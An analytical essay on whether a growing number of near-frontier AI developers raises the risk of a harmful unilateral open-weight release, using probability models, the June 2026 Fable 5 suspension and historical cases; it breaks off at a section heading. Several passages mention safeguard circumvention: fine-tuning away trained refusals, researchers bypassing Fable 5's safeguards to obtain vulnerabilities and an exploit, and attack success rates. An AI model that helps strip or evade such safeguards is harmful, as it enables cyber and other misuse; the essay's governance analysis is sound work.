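# Does a growing number of near-frontier AI developers raise the risk of unilateral release?

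## What it means for a developer to decide alone

A unilateral release is one that a single developer decides on alone, although the consequences reach people far outside its country and customer base. American companies still produce the most powerful AI models, and the United States and China together hold a large share of the world's leading researchers, computing power and investment. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes other governments as scrambling to respond, some by building models at home. Each project that succeeds adds an organisation that can decide for itself whether to release a powerful model.

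The developers that matter most here are near-frontier developers, whose best model is within about a year of the strongest publicly available models. This cutoff is rough, but it includes the publishers of the leading freely downloadable models, which the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put less than a year behind the best closed ones. The gap also depends on the task. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it ranged from 5 to 22 months, so a developer can be near the frontier in programming and well behind it in biology.

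### Published weights and hosted services

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned in an expensive training process (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. Companies often call such models "open source", but most of them keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

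The alternative is to offer the model as a service. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software call the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that a provider can monitor this traffic, limit its rate, check who the users are and block any of them at any time. A developer can do none of this when others run the model on their own hardware.

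Publication is also irreversible because copies spread beyond anyone's reach, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so the warning does not come only from critics of openness.

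Safeguards are also less effective after a model's weights are published. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model at home can leave them out. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can remove at little cost. One person who removes them can share the altered model with everyone else. Users can also weaken the refusals by accident, since even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes has this effect. Licence terms offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. When someone finds a flaw, a hosting company can fix it for all users at once, while the publisher of open weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

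This contrast needs two qualifications. First, large models are costly to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, needed at least $200,000 worth of chips, and DeepSeek v3 about $256,000. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, and smaller models trained to imitate the large ones can run on a personal computer, but Tse and colleagues still expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Second, safeguards on hosted models can fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time in late 2025.

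Open weights also do a great deal of good. Outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of trusting its developer, hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model that wasn't designed for them. Releasing the weights may still be right even though no one can undo it, but that permanence makes a mistake more harmful.

### Which decision a developer can take back

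Deploying a risky capability is a separate decision from publishing weights. A company can, for example, let customers use a model that finds exploitable flaws in software while keeping the weights to itself. It can later switch the model off or tighten its filters, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. An attacker keeps any flaws the model found, and a rival may have trained a weaker model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Ending a mistaken deployment therefore limits the harm without undoing all of it, but a company cannot withdraw weights it has published by mistake.

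In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps to try to learn something before the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It might, for example, offer the model through a monitored service first and as downloadable weights later. The French company Mistral gave selected partners a preview of its Large 4 model in October 2026, about three weeks before publishing the weights. A developer can also stage access without publishing the weights. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, at first judged no existing safeguards good enough for its Mythos model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it offered the public a version with safeguards. The US government then forced that version off the market.

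### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against help with hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners who used it to defend computer networks.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its other models remained available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts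 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It also warned that applying the standard behind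 the order to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

The company then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published include early access for government testers and prompt warning when someone finds a serious way round the safeguards.

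OpenAI ran into a milder version of the same thing. On 26 June it introduced its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had planned a wider launch but held back at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Commerce Department cleared the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, as its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms.

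Press accounts differ on the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the Anthropic controls lasted two weeks, while The Next Web reported roughly three. By Anthropic's own dates, the directive lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back after 19. Winter-Levy and co-authors write at one point that the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release, but OpenAI describes a request. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, also reports a request to which the company agreed. The difference matters because an order would have taken the decision away from OpenAI, while a request formally left it with the company, although OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse after seeing its main rival lose two products overnight.

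No standing rule required any of this. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the order described participation as voluntary and officials had not finished designing the framework, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government could still reverse a release decision within hours, because the weights were on machines controlled by an American company. Had Anthropic published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the directive would have come three days too late, and anyone running a downloaded copy could have ignored the new filter.

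### Why middle powers build their own models

Less than two weeks before the directive, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. They lost that access overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Winter-Levy and co-authors call this a reminder that much of the world relies on "the whims of the U.S. government" for the best AI.

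One answer is a sovereign AI project, a government-backed effort to build computing power, models or data at home. The Carnegie article does not recommend this to every country. Countries can also pool their money, concentrate on adopting AI quickly, or make themselves indispensable to the supply chain so that Washington hesitates to cut them off. The article argues that the right choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and how much better the best systems are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, it predicts that American restrictions will tighten and that leverage over the supply chain may then be the best option for some countries.

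Businesses have similar worries. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because access to closed models can end without warning. Chinese open models are an alternative, but Stock suggested that they might face export controls of their own or carry hidden changes that leak a company's secrets. Stock was selling a competing product, but he is right that once the weights are public, nobody can cut off the people who hold them. Businesses value that permanence, but it also makes a dangerous release impossible to correct.

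A sovereign project need not lead to a unilateral release. Some governments pay for data centres without training any models, some projects adapt an existing model, and a developer that reaches the frontier may keep its weights closed. Finding out how many could act alone requires counting them.

### The question

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described how one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that a second company considers too dangerous to release openly. The second company's caution then protects no one from the first company's release. The questions to settle are whether a harmful step that most developers would refuse becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, by how much, and compared with what.

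"Harmful" here means that the step does more damage than good overall, which excludes a release that someone misuses but that benefits far more people. The condition that most developers would refuse also matters, because if nearly all of them would publish a given model, the danger comes from a judgement they share, and one more developer hardly changes the outcome. The number of developers can matter when they disagree and one willing developer is enough for the release to happen.

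How much a new developer raises the risk depends on the developer. One that is two years behind the frontier, or that keeps its weights closed and answers to a strict regulator, adds less risk than a bold one close behind the leaders. The answer depends just as much on the comparison. One can compare a world with many near-frontier developers to a world with few, or to one in which middle powers rent all their AI from American companies. One can also consider a particular release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of the models and tools people can already download.

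Some people think each additional developer able to act alone raises the risk, because the most optimistic developer ends up deciding for everyone. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. Others think one more developer changes little, since newcomers mostly trail the leaders and release capabilities that are already available. Still others expect more developers to make the world safer, because more people would have the means to defend themselves and scrutinise AI, and control of it would be less concentrated.

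## The case that more developers mean more risk

The argument that more developers mean more risk rests on probability theory. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied unilateralist situations, in which any single member of a group can take or spoil an action that affects everyone. They showed that the unilateralist's curse can arise even when every member means well. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but the twentieth concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays the particles, cooling the planet for everyone.

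### The model

Suppose N developers have similar models and each must decide whether to publish its model's weights. Publication has a true value for the world, V*, which is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V*, so each developer makes its own estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

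Now take a harmful release, so that V* is negative. A developer publishes by mistake when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d is greater than −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

It holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N developers hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

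P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

F(−V*) is less than one, so its Nth power shrinks towards zero as N grows, and P rises towards one. This happens even though the individual developers are no more reckless than before, because there are more chances for one of them to make a large enough mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so value is measured in units of the typical error. At V* = −1, the harm is about as large as a typical mistake in estimating it. The table gives the probability, calculated from the formula, that somebody publishes at each of three levels of harm.

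| Number of developers | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

At V* = −1, a lone developer makes the harmful release 16% of the time, but in a group of ten, at least one developer does so 82% of the time. At V* = −2, most groups avoid the mistake, because a developer would have to make a very large error to think the release was good. The curse therefore mainly affects ambiguous releases, but it also makes plainly terrible ones more likely. The chance of the V* = −2 release rises from 2% with one developer to 21% with ten, which matters a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe.

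Whether a release is plainly terrible also depends on how well developers can measure harm. If both the harm and the typical error are ten times as large, the probabilities stay the same, so even a disastrous release can look ambiguous when estimates are poor. Estimates are poor at present. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) notes that existing evaluation methods do not yet give developers enough confidence to justify withholding a model.

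Each additional developer adds less risk than the one before, because it changes the outcome only if it publishes and no other developer would have. At V* = −1, the second developer adds 13 percentage points to the risk, the fifth adds 8 and the tenth adds 3.

### Auctions and juries

This problem is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high with two bidders, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. A company that overpays for an oil field loses its own money, but when a developer overrates a release, much of the harm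 falls on other people.

This result is consistent with the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem states that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Errors tend to cancel out in an average or a majority vote, but a unilateral release depends only on the highest estimate. If five developers voted on the release with V* = −1, a majority would approve it about 3% of the time. If each acted alone, at least one would publish 58% of the time. The difference of 55 percentage points is the chance that the release happens even though most of the five decided against it.

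A fully rational bidder would bid less to allow for the winner's curse, but people seem to adjust only partly. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. When winning was bad news about the value of the prize, participants bid 3.78 on average, while a bidder who accounted for this would have bid about 3.0. When winning was not bad news, they bid 2.03, very close to the theoretical 2.0, so a general eagerness to win does not explain the overbidding. A developer with a safety team and months to think may do better than a participant in a laboratory, but it would first have to notice that the winner's curse applies to its decision.

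### A higher bar for going ahead

A developer considering a release should ask how good it is likely to be if every other developer decides against it. Its own decision matters only in that case, because otherwise someone else will publish anyway. If all the others hold back, their estimates of the release's value were lower, which is evidence that the developer's own estimate is too high. The developer should therefore raise its action threshold, the estimated value at which it will go ahead with a release.

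Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for release in a simple case. The true values of possible releases follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad releases are equally common. Each developer's estimate of a release's value has a standard normal error, and all developers use the same threshold and know that the others do too. A lone developer should release whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and to 1 with four.

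With four developers and V* = −1, as before, at least one developer releases about half the time when the threshold is zero. When the threshold is 1, a developer makes this mistake only if it overestimates the value by more than 2, and the probability that any of the four does so falls to 9%. The higher threshold also prevents some good releases. A release with a true value of 0.5 goes ahead 77% of the time instead of 99%.

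Restraint works only if the developers share it. If one of the four raises its threshold to 1 and the other three stay at zero, the risk falls only from 50% to 42%.

They also need at least an estimate of N. Two developers that both use the threshold of 0.54 let the harmful release through 12% of the time. If ten developers use that threshold because each believes it has only one rival, the figure rises to 47%. Such undercounting is plausible, because a government may keep its project secret and a small company may be closer to the frontier than its competitors think.

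Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make such calculations in practice, because human reasoning is limited and the value of a decision can seldom be expressed as a single number. They propose a looser rule, the principle of conformity, which says that people in a unilateralist situation should hold back enough to cancel the curse, for example by voting or following existing laws.

### When everyone must hold back

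Some actions need every member's cooperation, so any one member can block them. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. The mathematics is the same as for unilateral release but with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic member decides whether the action happens.

A pause in AI development has this structure. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and stop related work. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. If even one developer carries on, it may still produce the dangerous capability.

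Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of keeping to the pause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 73% with three developers (0.9³), 59% with five and 35% with ten. Ten developers would each need about a 97% chance of keeping to the pause for it to be as likely to hold as it is with three.

Treaties face a similar difficulty. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a game theory paper, points out that an agreement needs every party's signature to begin, while most treaties, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, let any single party withdraw. Each new party is another that must sign and could later leave. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the large and growing number of independent AI developers among the reasons AI is harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were.

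The leading American companies accept that none of them can set the pace of AI alone. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism for developers and governments to jointly slow or pause frontier work (Quartz, 2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune).

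Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all labs would be better off slowing down but each gains by carrying on. Developers may face both this problem, in which a pause fails because of self-interest, and the unilateralist's curse, in which it can fail because they honestly disagree about whether pausing is wise.

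One defection can also lead to others. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that under the framework, OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities, the company may accept more risk in its own deployments if another developer releases a highly dangerous system and certain conditions hold. The developers' choices are then no longer independent, so the 35% figure for ten developers could be wrong in either direction. A shared commitment might keep all of them in the pause, or one departure might lead the rest to abandon it.

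Requiring several parties to approve a dangerous step does not remove the difficulty either. It makes reckless steps less likely, but it also makes good ones more likely to be blocked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Bostrom and colleagues in support of shared control over risky training runs, but notes that this gives each party a veto.

### The horsepox experiment

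A well-documented case from virology may be an example of the curse. In 2016 David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus from scratch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), they ordered DNA fragments by mail from a commercial supplier, assembled them into the virus's genome and obtained an infectious virus. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the work cost about $100,000.

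The method for synthesising horsepox was dangerous because it could help someone recreate smallpox, a close relative. Nobody had previously published a way to synthesise a virus of this family. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the virus officially survives only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

Tonix, the New York drug company that paid for the project, wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, and historical writings suggest that Edward Jenner's original vaccine may have come from a horse virus. But Seth Lederman, the Tonix executive behind the project, later said that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus had he known that a natural sample existed. He overestimated the project's value because he didn't know something that other people did. Sharing information before acting could have corrected his mistake.

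Publication was a second unilateral decision. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. Leading journals reject most papers for reasons unrelated to safety, so the rejections do not prove that the editors thought it dangerous. But researchers can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it, so publication can depend on the most willing editor.

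Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesising horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues work that should not be done. The answer depends on whether the work did more harm than good, and specialists disagree. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific basis for the claimed vaccine benefits was weak and the business case even weaker. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that synthesising such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse the method.

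In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) reports in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted, although the horsepox work had alarmed biosecurity experts and the editorial board of The Washington Post.

The case is unavoidably incomplete as evidence for the curse, because nobody knows how many teams considered the same experiment and decided against it. People who refrain seldom publish the fact. Without that number, we cannot tell whether Evans's team was unusually optimistic or simply the first to try something that most virologists would have done.

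The hydrogen bomb comes closer to filling this gap. Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably four governments knew how it worked, and all of them had kept the secret. Howard Morland, a journalist, then pieced the mechanism together from public sources for The Progressive, an American magazine. A federal court temporarily blocked the article in March 1979, but it eventually appeared. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, and that exposing it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Like the actors in the model, they were trying to serve the common good, but they reached a different answer from the four governments. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to have a dozen or two rabbits shipped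 to his Australian estate for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The argument applied to open weights

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford, accepted the reasoning in his 2016 *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but argued that society usually limits the problem. A chemist can send a promising drug molecule on to the next stage despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Armstrong expected such protection to be weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought future AI would combine all three. Rare disasters also leave little data, so estimates of them differ widely and the most optimistic estimate is further from the truth.

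*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to AI releases. Its catalogue of hazards, written for people who draft technical standards, includes disagreement between developers over how to release their models, because one unrestricted release undoes the others' caution.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reach a similar position without the formula in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They grant that open-source software, and most open AI so far, has done more good than harm, but expect some highly capable models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They think the decision to publish is so consequential that private labs should probably not make it alone.

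This is also their reply to the common defence that openness takes power away from a few large companies. Publishing weights lets more people build with AI, but one company still makes the decision to publish for everyone. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, justified publishing the company's image model by saying that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control so powerful a technology. *Democratising AI* (2023) observes that he did not address who should decide on such a release; Stability AI was itself unelected.

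*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and opposes promising in advance to publish weights regardless of test results. It also gives a reason to think that developers tend to underestimate the danger of a release. People keep improving a model after its release, so tests beforehand can understate what it will eventually be able to do. In the formula, such a bias would raise the risk for any number of developers.

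Supporters of open weights accept much of the factual basis for this argument. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of published weights but draws a different conclusion, because it argues that defenders will gain from having capable models of their own. In the formal model, the dispute is about whether V* is negative.

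A larger number of developers can also shorten the time that withholding a model delays its misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers an adversary that cannot get one developer's model but may obtain an equivalent through theft, its own research or a competitor's release. Each independent route has a rate, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. If a single competitor would supply an equivalent after five years on average, five independent competitors with the same rate would cut the average wait to one year. A developer that withholds its model then gives up the benefits of release for a much shorter delay. Withholding also delays defenders, who may have fewer ways to find a substitute, so Commey does not conclude that developers should always withhold.

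In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that testing would work only if it were global and had the Chinese government's support. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models. His reasoning still follows from the theoretical model, since a single developer outside the testing system could release the kind of AI model that all the others had tested and withheld.

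### What the result depends on

The formula gives exact answers because it leaves out a great deal. Applying its numbers to AI requires the following assumptions.

- Developers' errors are independent. If they rely on the same tests and share the same blind spots, they tend to be right or wrong together, and a newcomer adds less risk.
- All developers have an equivalent model and are equally likely to misjudge it. Suppose that a fifth developer joins the four that together have a 50% chance of making the V* = −1 mistake. A very careful newcomer, with a 2% chance of publishing, raises the total to 51%, while a bold one with a 50% chance raises it to 75%. One that lags too far behind to have the capability adds nothing.
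- Everyone acts for the common good. Commey describes a private lab as weighing its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself. A lab that bears little of the harm will publish more readily than the formula implies, although fear of lawsuits or of a damaged reputation could make it more cautious.
- Developers decide separately, each by its own standard. This is close to the truth for open weights, since Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to publish advanced models.
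- One release is enough to cause the whole harm. This fits published weights better than a hosted service, which the company can withdraw, and it fails if an equivalent model is already available for download.

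## The case that one more developer changes little

The formula for the unilateralist's curse treats each new developer as another independent chance of a mistake. Some people object that developers tend to misjudge the same releases, and that latecomers mostly publish capabilities that others have already published. If they are right, the risk depends on how bold the boldest capable publisher is and how soon it acts, and the number of other developers hardly matters.

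The free-market Washington think tank R Street argues in *Model Panic* that restricting one company's model does little to contain what the model can do. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos. While only a few organisations could use Mythos, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results within weeks by running older open-weight models on the same code. Their task was easier than Mythos's, because Mythos had already found flaws in that code. The cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business took a similar view in June 2026, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It read a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users.

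### When developers make the same mistake

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of their paper, that real agents are likely to have "non-independent information" and that allowing for it requires a far more complex model.

AI developers may well make the same mistakes, since they use many of the same public tests, build on each other's models and face similar commercial pressure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs started from Meta's Llama models, and that the success of freely licensed models later pushed competitors to publish theirs too. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent advocate of closed models, published weights in June 2025.

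The effect on the risk can be calculated by splitting each developer's error into a part shared by all developers and a private part. Suppose each part accounts for half the variance. The total variance is still 1, so each part has a standard deviation of √0.5, about 0.71, and the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5. For a release with V* = −1, a developer publishes by mistake if the two parts add up to more than 1.

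Once the shared part is fixed, only the private parts vary, and they are independent, so the original formula applies again. If the shared part is zero, a developer needs a private error above 1 to publish. Each developer has an 8% chance of this, and the chance that at least one of ten publishes is 56%. If the shared part is one standard deviation above zero, a private error of 0.29 is enough. Each developer then publishes 34% of the time, and at least one of ten almost always does (98%). If the shared part is one standard deviation below zero, the chance for the group is only 8%. Averaging over all possible values of the shared part, weighted by how likely each is, gives

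P = 1 − ∫ φ(z) Φ(√2 − z)^10 dz ≈ 54%.

Here z is the shared part measured in its own standard deviations, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. With fully independent errors, the figure was 82%. Ten developers whose errors are half shared therefore carry about the same risk as four or five independent ones.

| Number of developers | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | All of it shared |
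|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

If developers share all of their error, they all reach the same estimate. They then all publish or all hold back, so the risk is 16% however many developers there are.

Shared errors don't improve any single developer's judgment, and they make voting less useful. When half the variance in the developers' errors is shared, the chance that a majority of five developers approves this release rises from 3% to 11%, and the advantage of a vote over separate decisions shrinks from 55 percentage points to about 30.

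The argument also assumes that the newcomer shares the existing developers' errors. Suppose ten developers share their error completely, so the risk is 16%. An eleventh that uses the same tests and reasons in the same way adds no risk. If the eleventh's error is entirely independent, the risk rises to 29%, the same increase as going from one independent developer to two. A government-backed lab with its own evaluators and its own reasons to publish could be such a newcomer.

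The number of developers may also matter less if they know about the unilateralist's curse and allow for it. The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case in which each agent receives a private signal that is right 75% of the time. If every agent acts on a favourable signal, a harmful action goes ahead 44% of the time with two agents and 99% of the time with fifteen. Rational agents correct for this by acting on only some favourable signals. With fifteen agents, each acts on about 15% of them, and the chance of the harmful action falls to about 43%, almost the same as with two.

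Like a higher action threshold, this caution works only if the agents know how many others there are and all of them practise it. Another drawback is that with fifteen agents, about 18% of the good actions never happen. One commenter on the essay objected that the analysis does not hold if the errors in the signals are not independent, so it cannot simply be combined with the argument from shared errors.

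### Developers who arrive late

In the analysis so far, each developer makes a single decision, and all of them make it at the same time. In practice, developers gain a capability at different times, and a latecomer may find that someone else has already published it.

Suppose that every developer with a certain capability publishes it at a constant rate of 0.1 a month, so that a lone developer takes ten months on average. The rates of independent developers add, as in Commey's model of how adversaries find substitutes, so with n developers the expected wait for the first release is 10/n months. A second developer cuts the wait from ten months to five, while an eighth cuts it from 1.43 months to 1.25, or by about five days.

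If the eighth developer gains the capability six months after the others, the chance that none of the seven has published by then is e^(−0.7 × 6), or about 1.5%. In the other 98.5% of cases the weights are already public, so the newcomer cannot affect the date of the first release. Even when none of the seven has published, the newcomer is only one of eight developers equally likely to go first, so it publishes first in only about 0.2% of all cases. On average, it brings the first release forward by about two hours.

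These numbers depend on how quickly the existing developers publish compared with how far behind the newcomer is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. With a lag of three months instead of six, the chance that none of the other seven developers has published by the time the newcomer catches up rises from 1.5% to 12%. If the lag stays at six months but each developer takes 50 months on average to publish, the chance is 43%.

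The model also covers only the first release, although a later one can reach more people. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model. The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A later release that offers a known capability in a form that is cheap to run could therefore add users, including malicious ones.

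### If the others stop publishing

A newcomer's release can be redundant only if other developers keep publishing models, and many currently do. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, and in a ranking from December 2025 they found 22 Chinese releases ahead of the best American open model. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its hacking ability was comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

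If six of the seven existing publishers close their models, the expected wait for a release without the newcomer is ten months. The newcomer still arrives six months late, but there is now a 55% chance (e^(−0.6)) that the remaining publisher has not released a model by then. If so, the newcomer cuts the expected remaining wait from ten months to five. On average, it brings the release forward by 0.55 × 5, or about 2.7 months.

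The table shows how much sooner the first release comes on average when one developer joins.

| Other developers still publishing | Newcomer with no lag | Newcomer six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 51 days | 15 days |
| 3 | 25 days | 4 days |
| 7 | 5 days | 2 hours |

If nobody else publishes, the newcomer releases a capability that would otherwise have stayed private. The release comes on average sixteen months after the leaders gained the capability, which is the six-month lag plus a ten-month wait.

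The view that one more developer changes little therefore relies on other companies continuing to release open models, and several may stop at once. Commey acknowledges that the model of independent rates excludes common shocks, which change several developers' behaviour at the same time. Most of the leading publishers of open models are in China and answer to the same government. Meinhardt and colleagues found that state support had played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open models but saw no guarantee that it would continue. R Street, which thinks restrictions on models are largely futile, warns that Beijing seems to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

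Even a small chance of such a shock has a large effect on the average. If there is a 10% chance that a government decision leaves only one of the seven publishers open, a newcomer six months behind brings the release forward by about eight days on average, instead of two hours. Almost all of that comes from the scenario in which the other six close. A government deciding whether to fund an open developer may therefore learn little from how redundant that developer's releases would be today.

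### The most permissive developer

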